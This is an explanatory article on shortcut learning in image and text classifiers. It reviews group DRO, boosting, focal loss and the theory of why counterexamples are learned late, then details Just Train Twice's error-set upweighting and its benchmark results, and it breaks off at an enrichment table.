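# Upweighting hard or early-misclassified training examples to counter learned shortcuts

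## Shortcuts, groups and the older practice of weighting hard examples

Shortcut learning is a common failure of classifiers, programs that learn from examples to assign labels to inputs. The classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people later use the program. For instance, one neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays based its predictions on image markers that differed between hospitals, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe that case and several like it in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They also complain that research on the problem has split into communities that mostly cite their own members and use different terms, such as spurious correlations, simplicity bias, the Clever Hans effect and distributional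 robustness.

One way to counter a learned shortcut is to train a first model, treat the training examples it misclassifies as likely exceptions to the shortcut, and give those examples more weight when training a second model. Researchers were giving difficult examples extra weight long before they studied shortcuts, but originally for other purposes.

### Waterbirds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, an image dataset that has become the standard illustration of learned shortcuts. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a new background, either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all the rest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds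 appear on land.

The table below gives the training counts from *Mind the GAP* (2024), which lists them under the correct names. It also gives the accuracy that *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports on new images of each kind after ordinary training.

| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 73.3% |
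| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% |

(A warning for anyone who checks these counts elsewhere: Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, print the same four numbers with waterbirds and landbirds exchanged, and water and land exchanged too, so that the smallest group appears to be landbirds on water.)

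A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly (95%). The network in the table does better than that rule, since it recognises nearly three quarters of the birds on the "wrong" background. But the background still clearly affects its predictions, which is hard to see from its average accuracy of 97.3%. Researchers conventionally calculate that average by weighting each group by its share of the training set. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, and counting every test image once gives the same network an accuracy of about 86%.

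The background in this dataset is a *shortcut feature*, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The bird is the *core feature*, which determines the label wherever the model will be used. The 4,555 training images on which the shortcut points to the correct label are *aligned examples*, and the other 240, on which it points to the wrong label, are *counterexamples*. A *group* is all the examples with the same label and the same shortcut value, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups.

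Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. Every image has the same say in this average, so the 56 waterbirds on land account for barely 1% of it. To see how a model treats them one has to look at groups separately, and the usual measure is the worst-group error:

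$$\max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x) \neq y] \,\big|\, g\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the model $f_\theta$ gives the wrong label and 0 otherwise, so its expected value within a group g is that group's error rate. The maximum is the highest error rate of any group. *Worst-group accuracy* is one minus this number, or 72.6% for the network in the table.

Training longer does not fix the problem. When Sagawa and colleagues ran ERM to convergence on Waterbirds, the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but its accuracy on new images from its worst group was only 60.0%. It had fitted the counterexamples but learned too little from them that generalized to other birds.

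### Three more benchmarks

Most of the research discussed here tests its methods on Waterbirds and three other datasets.

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the label is whether the person has blond hair. The shortcut is gender, because 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 images show blond men.

MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word in the second sentence ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"), because contradictions in this crowdsourced dataset often contain one.

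CivilComments consists of online forum comments labeled as toxic or non-toxic. The shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a gender, race or religion, which is more common in toxic comments than in non-toxic ones.

In these three datasets, the shortcut predicts the label less cleanly than in Waterbirds. In CelebA most women are not blond either, so gender is a strong clue only for men, and the non-blond class divides almost evenly between the sexes. In MultiNLI, by Idrissi and colleagues' counts, only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word. About 76% of those are contradictions, but the shortcut is of little use for the other 93% of the data, and Liu and colleagues found no clear way to sort the pairs into aligned examples and counterexamples. In CivilComments a comment that mentions an identity is about twice as likely to be toxic as one that does not (16% against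 8%), but it is still probably not toxic.

A model may do badly on a group because its label is rare, with the shortcut playing little part. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ratio of the larger class to the smaller is 3.3 to 1 in Waterbirds, 5.7 to 1 in CelebA and nearly 8 to 1 in CivilComments, while MultiNLI has equal classes. The paper also notes that two versions of CivilComments are in use. One merges all identities into a single yes-or-no attribute, which gives four groups, and the other keeps eight identities separate, which gives sixteen overlapping groups. Worst-group figures from the two versions are not comparable.

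### Group DRO, the comparison with full information

If someone has recorded which group each training example belongs to, there is a direct way to protect the worst one. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average over all examples with the average loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the training examples in group g. A group's size no longer determines its weight in the objective. If the 56 waterbirds on land have the highest average loss, the objective equals that loss, and the 3,498 landbirds on land have no effect on it until their own average loss becomes the highest.

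Jumping from group to group in this way makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues devised a smoother procedure that keeps a weight for every group. At each step, the algorithm raises a group's weight exponentially with that group's loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and then updates the model on each example in proportion to its group's weight.

With careful tuning, this raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI, while average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. Sampling every group equally often, a cruder approach, came close on the two image datasets (88.0% and 83.3%) but fell slightly below ERM on MultiNLI.

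The gains depend on stopping the network from fitting its training data perfectly, either by ending training early or by strongly penalizing large parameters. Once the loss reaches zero on every training example, there is no worst group left to improve. When Sagawa and colleagues trained both methods to convergence on CelebA with the usual settings, group DRO and ERM each scored 41.1% on the worst group. With a strong penalty, group DRO scored 86.7% and ERM scored 37.8%.

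Group DRO needs *group labels*, which record each example's group membership, for the entire training set, but not for the examples it later classifies. These labels are expensive because, in CivilComments for example, someone has to mark every identity mentioned in each comment. In many applications, nobody knows in advance which attribute to annotate. Delzer and Bender, who use group DRO as a baseline, found that the dependence on group labels hinders the practical use of many correction methods. The labels need not be perfect, however. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes, and group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups.

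Papers on methods that train without group labels usually report how much of the gap between ERM and group DRO the method closes. Liu and colleagues call group DRO an oracle that sets an upper bound on the performance of such methods. It is a reasonable benchmark but not a strict upper bound. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, sampling groups equally scored 72.0% on CivilComments and group DRO scored 69.9%, though the difference was about the size of the error bars.

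### Boosting

The idea of learning from one's mistakes by weighting them goes back at least to boosting, which began as an answer to a theoretical question. Suppose a learning procedure can produce only crude rules, each slightly better than a coin toss. Is there a way to combine them into an accurate one? Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, describe the best-known method, AdaBoost, which they had introduced in 1995. It trains a series of crude rules on the same data and changes the weights of the examples after each:

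$$D_{t+1}(i) = \frac{D_t(i)\, e^{-\alpha_t y_i h_t(x_i)}}{Z_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}$$

$D_t(i)$ is the weight of example i in round t. The label $y_i$ and the rule's prediction $h_t(x_i)$ are each +1 or −1, so their product is +1 when the prediction is correct and −1 when it is wrong. The error $\varepsilon_t$ is the total weight of the examples the rule misclassifies, and $Z_t$ rescales the new weights to sum to one.

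Suppose there are ten examples, each with weight 0.1, and the first rule misclassifies three of them. Then ε is 0.3 and α is ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.42. The weight of each misclassified example is multiplied by $e^{0.42}$, about 1.53, and rises to 0.153. The weights of the other seven are divided by the same factor and fall to 0.065. The weights now sum to 0.917, and dividing by that total gives each of the three hard examples a weight of 0.167 and each of the seven easy ones 0.071. The three hard examples now hold exactly half of the total weight. The misclassified examples end up with half in every round, whatever the error was, so the rule just trained would score no better than chance on the reweighted data, and the next rule has to learn something else. AdaBoost's final prediction is a vote of all the rules, each weighted in proportion to its α.

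It is instructive to run the same arithmetic on Waterbirds. If the first crude rule were "go by the background", its errors would be precisely the 240 counterexamples, and after one round each of them would weigh about 19 times as much as an aligned example. The second rule would train on data in which the background is useless. So far this is just what one would want against a shortcut. But AdaBoost would keep the background rule, with an α of about 1.47, as a member of the final vote. Its purpose is to reduce the error on data like the training data, where the background is a very good rule indeed. (Freund and Schapire also observed that the heaviest examples often turn out to be mislabelled or ambiguous, a weakness that later methods inherit.)

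### Hard-example mining and focal loss

In computer vision, researchers focused on hard examples because easy ones far outnumbered them. An object detector must classify many regions of each image, and almost all of them are background. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) report in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* that there can be 100,000 background regions for every object. They trace the usual solution to work on face detection by Sung and Poggio in the mid-1990s. Researchers train a detector on all the faces and a small random set of background patches, run it on more images, add its false alarms to the training set, and train again.

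Pausing training to search for false alarms is too slow for deep networks, which need hundreds of thousands of small updates. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore moved the search inside each update. They compute the loss on all roughly 4,000 candidate regions in a pair of images, discard near-duplicates, and train only on the 128 with the highest loss. This raised a mid-sized network's score on a standard detection benchmark by 2.4 points.

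Focal loss reaches a similar end without selecting anything. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, multiply the ordinary loss on an example by a factor that shrinks as the model grows more confident in the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{FL}(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here p is the probability that the model currently assigns to the correct label, and γ sets how sharply the factor falls. With γ = 2, the value Lin and colleagues found best, an example with p = 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its ordinary loss, and one with p = 0.968 about a thousandth. A misclassified example, with p at or below 0.5, keeps at least a quarter of its loss. Lin and colleagues note that robust losses do the opposite, reducing the weight of examples with large errors on the assumption that they are outliers. Focusing on hard examples suited their problem because they had too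 many easy background regions, whose small losses added up and outweighed the rest.

### When errors became evidence

In all of this work, a hard example was one that the model had yet to get right, and its weight did not depend on why it was hard. People who used boosting and hard-example mining assumed that new data would resemble the training data, and they judged the methods by overall accuracy.

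Researchers studying shortcuts found another use for a model's errors. If a classifier has learned to rely on the background, the images it gets wrong will mostly be waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so its errors can roughly substitute for the group labels that group DRO requires. Several teams began to build on this around 2019. Just Train Twice, by Liu and colleagues, is the simplest of these methods and upweights the examples that a briefly trained first model misclassifies. The goal also shifted to high accuracy on the worst group, even if that means losing some average accuracy. The first model is discarded, since it is trained only to reveal which examples the shortcut gets wrong.

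But the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence classified essentially all of their training examples correctly, including the counterexamples, so errors at that point can't be used to identify the counterexamples. The method can work only if, for some period during training, the network classifies the aligned examples correctly but still misclassifies the others.

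## Why the exceptions to a shortcut are often learned late

On many of the usual benchmarks, networks learn the shortcut well before the core feature, and there is some theory to explain why. But researchers have also built datasets on which this order does not hold.

### Harmful and harmless shortcuts

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) first asked under what conditions a network learns a shortcut. One of their datasets, Colored MNIST, consists of 60,000 images of handwritten digits with color added. Each digit had its own color in 99% of the training images and one of nine other colors in the rest. They trained a small network to name the digit and tested it on images in which every digit appeared equally often in every color.

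Then they swapped the roles, so that the network had to name the color and the digit was the shortcut. They did the same with Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, where each kind is usually paired with one type of image damage, such as snow, fog or pixelation.

| Task | Shortcut | Accuracy after biased training | Accuracy after unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|
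| Name the digit | Color | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Name the color | Digit | 99.97% | 100.00% |
| Name the object | Type of damage | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Name the type of damage | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

Nam and colleagues call a shortcut malignant if it lowers accuracy on unbiased data, and benign if it does not. In their colored-digit data, color predicts the digit exactly as well as the digit predicts color, but only color was a malignant shortcut. They argue that a network relies on a shortcut only when the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature.

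Even when the shortcut was malignant, the network did not rely on color alone. A network that used only color would have scored 10% on the unbiased test, because only one image in ten had the matching color. The trained network correctly classified about 45% of the counterexamples in the test. Its overall score depended heavily on the share of counterexamples in the training data, and was 77.63% when they made up 5% and 35.34% when they made up 0.5%.

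Nam and colleagues found that under a malignant shortcut, the loss on aligned training examples quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on counterexamples rose at first and began to fall only after that. Under a benign shortcut the two curves were almost indistinguishable, so an upweighting method could not have used early errors to find the counterexamples, though there would also have been nothing to fix. They compare the malignant case to earlier experiments in which networks fitted correctly labeled examples before randomly labeled ones. This suggests that an example learned late may be mislabeled rather than a counterexample to the shortcut.

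This explanation risks being circular, since the main evidence that color is "easier" than digits is that the network learned it first. Nam and colleagues also varied the difficulty directly. As they made the image damage more severe, accuracy at naming objects fell from 35.37% to 22.72%, which fits their explanation. But severe damage also makes the object harder to see, so it is unclear whether this or the easier shortcut lowered accuracy. When they varied how consistent each color was in Colored MNIST, accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of 50%.

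### A condition on strength and frequency

A definition of "easier" that does not depend on the outcome requires a mathematical model. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyze one with two classes and derive a condition for the early split:

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c$$

Here α is the share of training examples that are aligned, which must be more than half. It is unrelated to the α in AdaBoost. The factor 2α − 1 is the share of aligned examples minus the share of counterexamples. The strengths of the shortcut and the core feature are $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$. In this model, a feature's strength is how far a training step on one example moves the network's output on another example through that feature.

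The condition comes from adding up these movements at the start of training. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the margin of an example be the network's output multiplied by the label, so that a positive margin means a correct prediction. The margins start at zero on average, and every example pushes equally hard on the weights. Through the core feature, each example's push improves the margin of all the others. Through the shortcut, aligned examples push one way and counterexamples push the other way, and they partly cancel. What remains helps the aligned examples and hurts the counterexamples. The initial speeds of the two margins are therefore

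$$\text{aligned: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\beta_c + \beta_s(2\alpha-1)\big], \qquad \text{counterexample: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\beta_c - \beta_s(2\alpha-1)\big]$$

and the second is negative exactly when the condition holds.

With 95% of examples aligned, as in Waterbirds, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the shortcut must be more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as strong as the core feature for the network to start by misclassifying counterexamples. With 60% aligned, 2α − 1 is only 0.2, and the shortcut must be more than five times as strong. Suppose it is twice as strong, with $\beta_c = 1$ and $\beta_s = 2$. At 95%, the margins of aligned examples grow at a rate of 1.4 while those of counterexamples fall at 0.4. At 60%, both grow, at 0.7 and 0.3. The network still learns the counterexamples more slowly, but a method that looks for misclassified examples would miss them because the network does not start by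 getting them wrong.

Fazla and Hashemi's theorem covers the period just after training starts. If the condition holds, then before some time T′ every aligned example has a positive expected margin and a loss below log 2, and every counterexample has a negative expected margin and a loss above log 2. "Expected" means averaged over the random starting weights, and log 2, about 0.69, is the loss of a model that gives both labels a probability of one half. During this period, an average network would therefore misclassify every counterexample and no aligned examples.

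However, the theorem does not give the length of the window. It follows from the direction in which the margins first move, so T′ could be very short. Calculating how the initial speeds change suggests why the window closes. Whenever the condition holds, the fall in the counterexamples' margins begins to slow immediately. This is at least consistent with the rise and later fall in loss that Nam and colleagues saw.

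So far every example has had the same feature strengths. Fazla and Hashemi also work out a version in which they differ, and there a counterexample starts out on the wrong side only if

$$\beta^s_k\, S_s > \beta^c_k\, S_c$$

where $\beta^s_k$ and $\beta^c_k$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature in example k. $S_c$ is the sum of the core strengths over the whole training set, and $S_s$ is the sum of the shortcut strengths over aligned examples minus the sum over counterexamples. A waterbird on land that fills most of the picture, with little forest visible behind it, could well fail this test. The network would then get it right from the beginning, and it would never enter the error set even though it is a counterexample.

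These results rest on two strong assumptions: that the network is infinitely wide, and that it processes the core feature and the shortcut with entirely separate weights. The first puts the network in the neural tangent kernel regime, where training in effect reweights features that were there from the start. To check the results on a real network, Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on Waterbirds. They recorded its outputs for landbirds on land, showing it the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. The response to the background settled much sooner than the response to the bird.

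CelebA fits the model less well. If "blond woman" and "man who is not blond" count as the aligned combinations, only about 55% of the training images are aligned, so gender would have to be roughly ten times as strong a feature as hair color to meet the model's condition. Ordinary training still does very badly on blond men, but the condition doesn't account for the rarity of the blond label, which also makes accuracy on them worse.

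### A network that has to form its features

Real networks are useful largely because they form new features during training, which cannot happen in the tangent kernel regime. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a small network that does form new features. The network has two layers of weights and uses ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive inputs unchanged. It learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. Every batch is new, so the network cannot succeed by memorizing examples.

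Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. This function, exclusive or (XOR), is a classic test because neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in a fraction α of the examples. The remaining d − 3 numbers are noise.

(Readers who go to the papers should watch the notation. LaBonte and Muthukumar write λ for the share of counterexamples, so that a smaller λ means a stronger shortcut. Qiu and colleagues, discussed below, write λ for the share of aligned examples. Here α is the aligned share throughout.)

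If the shortcut is strong enough, the network ends up relying on it entirely. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on aligned examples and to zero on counterexamples. This happens even though the training run is long enough for the same kind of network to learn XOR without the shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide the training run into three phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. Each unit has a weight on the shortcut and an output weight, and by the end of this phase the two have the same sign in every unit. From then on they reinforce each other.
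- **Phase Ib** is longer but still a small part of the run. The shortcut weights grow exponentially, at a speed proportional to the same 2α − 1 that appears in Fazla and Hashemi's condition. The core weights can also grow exponentially, but the constant push that gets them going is smaller by a factor of about √d. With 10,000 inputs that is a factor of a hundred. By the end of the phase the network's answer is simply the third number.
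- **Phase II** takes up most of the run. The network is now confident and correct on nearly all the data, and an example with a large positive margin has almost no effect on the weights. Growth of the shortcut weights slows down, and growth of the core weights practically stops.

In this model, the network learns the core feature late for two reasons. At first, it just learns the core feature more slowly than the shortcut. Later, its success with the shortcut removes most of the pressure to learn anything else.

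The proof requires the share of counterexamples to be much smaller than 1/log d:

$$1-\alpha \ll \frac{1}{\log d}$$

This condition requires the share of counterexamples to shrink toward zero as d goes to infinity, so it does not give a cutoff for a dataset of fixed size, such as Waterbirds, where the share is 5%. The condition is required only for the analysis of Phase II. The analysis of Phase I, in which the network comes to depend on the shortcut, also holds when the share stays constant.

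What happens after Phase I in the constant case is still uncertain. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough counterexamples, the shortcut weights grew, overshot and shrank again, and at around step 500 several units picked up XOR. The network split into one set of units for the core feature and another for the shortcut, and it eventually classified both kinds of example correctly without forgetting the shortcut. For theory, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only an idealized calculation for a single unit. It starts from the point at which the shortcut weight has settled, and gives the time until the core weight catches up:

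$$\tau^* = \frac{\log\!\big(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\big)}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $w_0$ is the initial size of the core weight, and time is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. With $w_0 = 0.01$, the wait is about 18 units of time if 5% of the examples are counterexamples and about 59 if 1% are. If full networks behave similarly, rarer counterexamples leave more time to identify them from the network's errors. A proof for full networks remains open, and LaBonte and Muthukumar expect it to need new techniques.

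They draw one practical lesson for Just Train Twice, which is that its first model must train at least until the end of Phase I. If training stops sooner, the network has not yet learned to rely on the shortcut, so its errors may have little to do with which examples are counterexamples.

### When the network learns both features together

In the XOR model, the shortcut is a single number and the core feature is a combination of two, so it is not very surprising that the shortcut is learned first. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) controls how much simpler the shortcut is. Its inputs are also lists of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a function of some of the numbers and always gives the label, while the shortcut is a function of different numbers and agrees with the label in a fraction α of the examples.

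When both functions are parities, the usual account works well. A parity is the product of several of the numbers, and knowing all but one of them does not help predict it. With a shortcut made from 4 numbers and a core feature made from 10, the network's reliance on the shortcut spiked early, and the core feature emerged only later. Qiu and colleagues also calculate how much a learned shortcut slows down the core feature. If one part of the network already uses the shortcut as well as possible and the rest has learned almost nothing, the gradient that builds up the core feature falls to 4α(1 − α) of what it would be without the correlation, where α is the fraction of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. That is 96% when α is 60%, 19% when it is 95%, and about 4% when it is 99%. In their experiments, the delay was also small until α reached about 80%, and then grew quickly.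 Given an endless supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even when α was 99%.

Staircase functions behave differently. A staircase is a sum in which each term adds one more number to the product:

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_k$$

The function's value is +1 if the sum is zero or more and −1 otherwise. For the numbers +1, −1 and +1, the terms are +1, −1 and −1, which sum to −1, so the value is −1. Partial learning improves accuracy on a staircase, unlike on a parity. With three terms, the first number alone gives the right answer in three cases out of four. A network can learn that term, then the next, and improve a little each time. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is closer to how networks learn from real data.

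If the core feature and the shortcut are both staircases, the network can learn both at once. In the hardest version, the core feature had 14 terms, the shortcut had 10, and 90% of the 60,000 training examples were aligned. These definitions imply that the first term of the core feature matches the label in about 60% of the training examples and the first term of the shortcut in about 59%, so neither is much easier to begin learning. The shortcut is simpler as a whole and still damages the final model, but the network never finishes learning it before starting on the core feature. An early model's mistakes are therefore a mixture of counterexamples and aligned examples it has not yet learned.

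Qiu and colleagues also built an image version. Each picture combined a cat or a dog, which determined the label, with a truck or a car, which agreed with the label 95% of the time. To use this shortcut, a network must learn to tell trucks from cars, which is much harder than learning a color or a background.

On both datasets, Just Train Twice and SPARE, another method that infers groups early in training, picked out the likely counterexamples after every epoch of the first model's training. Each selection was scored by its Jaccard index, which is the number of examples in both the selection and the true set of counterexamples, divided by the number in at least one of them. A perfect selection scores 1. Neither method reached 0.5 at any epoch. The staircase data contained about 6,000 counterexamples, so a method that selected 6,000 examples would have needed to get about 4,000 right to score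 0.5.

Qiu and colleagues then took the best selection of examples from any epoch, gave those examples extra weight and trained a second model. Its worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircase data and 53% on the images. Both tasks have two classes, so random guessing would score 50%, and they report that the extra weight brought no improvement. A poor choice of epoch cannot explain this, because they had already picked the best one using the true groups, which nobody would know in practice.

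The network could learn both tasks when the shortcut did not predict the label in the training data. It reached the equivalent of 88% accuracy on the staircase data and 85% on the images, averaged over balanced groups. Retraining only the last layer of the biased network on balanced data gave about 81% and 78%. The biased network had therefore learned a good deal about the core feature, even though its errors did not indicate which examples were counterexamples.

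The early split may not be limited to easy benchmarks, and staircases may not be typical of real data, since both of the hard datasets were designed to cause trouble. But Qiu and colleagues point out that the benchmarks that made these methods popular favor them. Waterbirds and Colored MNIST pair a very simple shortcut with a much harder core feature, which is the most favorable case. On the real datasets Qiu and colleagues tested, the methods were also poor at picking out counterexamples. Text datasets such as MultiNLI and CivilComments are harder still because the words that make up the shortcut also contribute to the meaning, so removing a "not" from a sentence can change its correct label.

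The order of learning also depends on the optimizer and the learning rate. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain SGD with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, on Qiu and colleagues' staircase data. The network trained with SGD relied heavily on the shortcut, while the one trained with Adam learned more of the core feature. Nam and colleagues, however, used Adam in all their experiments and still saw the early split. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes a related effect on Colored MNIST. At a high learning rate, large updates, presumably caused by misclassified counterexamples, repeatedly reduced the network's growing use of color.

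Pretraining can matter even more. When Qiu and colleagues started from a network pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, it made little use of the shortcut in their combined images at any stage of training, even when the shortcut was very reliable. On Waterbirds, a network starting from random weights never learned to recognize the birds.

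## Just Train Twice, upweighting the errors of an early-stopped model

Just Train Twice, by Liu and colleagues, directly uses the early split. It uses group labels to choose its settings, but not in either of its two training runs.

### The algorithm

The method has four steps:

1. Train the first model on the whole training set with ERM, and stop after T epochs (passes through the data).
2. Run the first model on the same training examples and collect the ones it misclassifies. These form the error set, E.
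3. Build a new training set that contains every member of E λ times and every other example once. The number λ is the upweight factor.
4. Discard the first model and train the final model on the new set, again with ERM.

Repeating an example λ times has the same effect on the total loss as multiplying its loss by λ, so the final model minimizes

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_i = \lambda \text{ if } i \in E, \text{ otherwise } w_i = 1$$

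Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example i and $w_i$ is that example's weight. With λ = 1, or with an empty error set, this is ordinary training. Every member of E counts equally, whether the first model was narrowly or confidently wrong about it, whereas focal loss and similar methods grade examples by difficulty. The error set also stays fixed throughout the second run. (Recomputing it frequently lowered accuracy on Waterbirds.)

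The two models share an architecture, which is a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a pretrained language model, for text. Liu and colleagues chose T, λ and the other settings by the final model's worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of examples that does have group labels. They settled on these values:

| Dataset | T (epochs) | λ | Learning rate | Penalty on large parameters |
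|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

On the two text datasets they tried only upweight factors of 4, 5 and 6 and ended up with the largest, so a larger one might have done better. (The sample command for MultiNLI that Liu and colleagues published with their code uses 4.)

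Sixty epochs is still early stopping on Waterbirds because the dataset is small. With 64 images per update, 60 epochs are about 4,500 updates, while one epoch of CelebA, with 128 images per update, is about 1,270. The learning rate is also a hundredth of the one Liu and colleagues use for their ERM baseline on Waterbirds. By a crude conversion, the first model moves about as far in 60 epochs as the baseline does in its first 0.6 epochs.

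### How long to train the first model

Liu and colleagues varied T between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds. The final model's worst-group accuracy was high when T was between 40 and 60, and lower outside that range.

If T is too small, the first model has not yet learned to rely on the background, which is the danger LaBonte and Muthukumar warned of.

If T is too large, the first model begins to fit the counterexamples too. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a model with ERM on Waterbirds using the usual settings, its accuracy on the worst group's training images was 7.1% after one epoch, so an error set taken then would have included nearly all of those images. When training ended after 300 epochs, the error set would have been empty.

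With Liu and colleagues' settings, though, the error set would probably never become empty. Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM for 300 epochs with the same low learning rate and heavy penalty, and the network still misclassified 2.4% of the training images, or about 115. Its accuracy on the worst group was 35.7%. If that group was waterbirds on land, the error set would have contained 36 of its 56 training images, compared with 49 in the error set Liu and colleagues used. So under a heavy penalty, a large T is probably a problem because the error set gradually loses the examples that most need extra weight.

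*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) compares tuning T to tuning the penalty on the first model's parameters in CNC, another two-stage method. In both, the aim is to avoid underfitting and overfitting, because either makes the first model's predictions less informative about the shortcut.

### Results on the four benchmarks

The table gives Liu and colleagues' results as worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses. The last column is Just Train Twice's gain over ERM divided by group DRO's gain over ERM.

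| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 95% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.2 points on average, and average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Liu and colleagues call this drop modest, which is fair for three of the datasets, but on CelebA the average error rate nearly tripled, from 4.4% to 12.0%. Group DRO did better on CelebA's worst group and lost only 2.7 points of average accuracy.

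The paper's headline claim is that the method closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. This figure is the mean of the four shares in the table's last column. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 78%. Liu and colleagues give 85% in the conference proceedings abstract, which neither calculation produces, and 73% in their conference slides. The 73% is the mean of the shares in a slightly different table (with 86.0% for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, for example).

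These percentages also depend on the ERM baseline. For the first three datasets, Liu and colleagues took the group DRO results from Sagawa and colleagues but trained their own ERM models. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model scored 63.7% on the worst group in Waterbirds, and against that baseline Just Train Twice would have closed 83% of the gap. Later replications, which tuned ERM more thoroughly, found much smaller gains.

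Group DRO is a weaker point of comparison on CivilComments than on the other datasets. Liu and colleagues evaluated all methods on sixteen overlapping groups, but group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups, so they trained it on four.

### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues then used the training set's group labels, which the method does not use, to check which examples it had upweighted. For each dataset, they took the group on which ERM had the lowest test accuracy. They measured recall, the fraction of that group that is in the error set, and precision, the fraction of the error set that belongs to that group. The last column below is derived from the others and is not in their paper.

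| Dataset | Worst group under ERM | Share of training data | Precision | Recall | All examples misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | about 5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation word | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments mentioning Christians | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | about 11% |

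Recall is high on three of the datasets. Precision is low everywhere, so most of the examples that receive extra weight come from other groups. To see which ones, Liu and colleagues calculated each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data:

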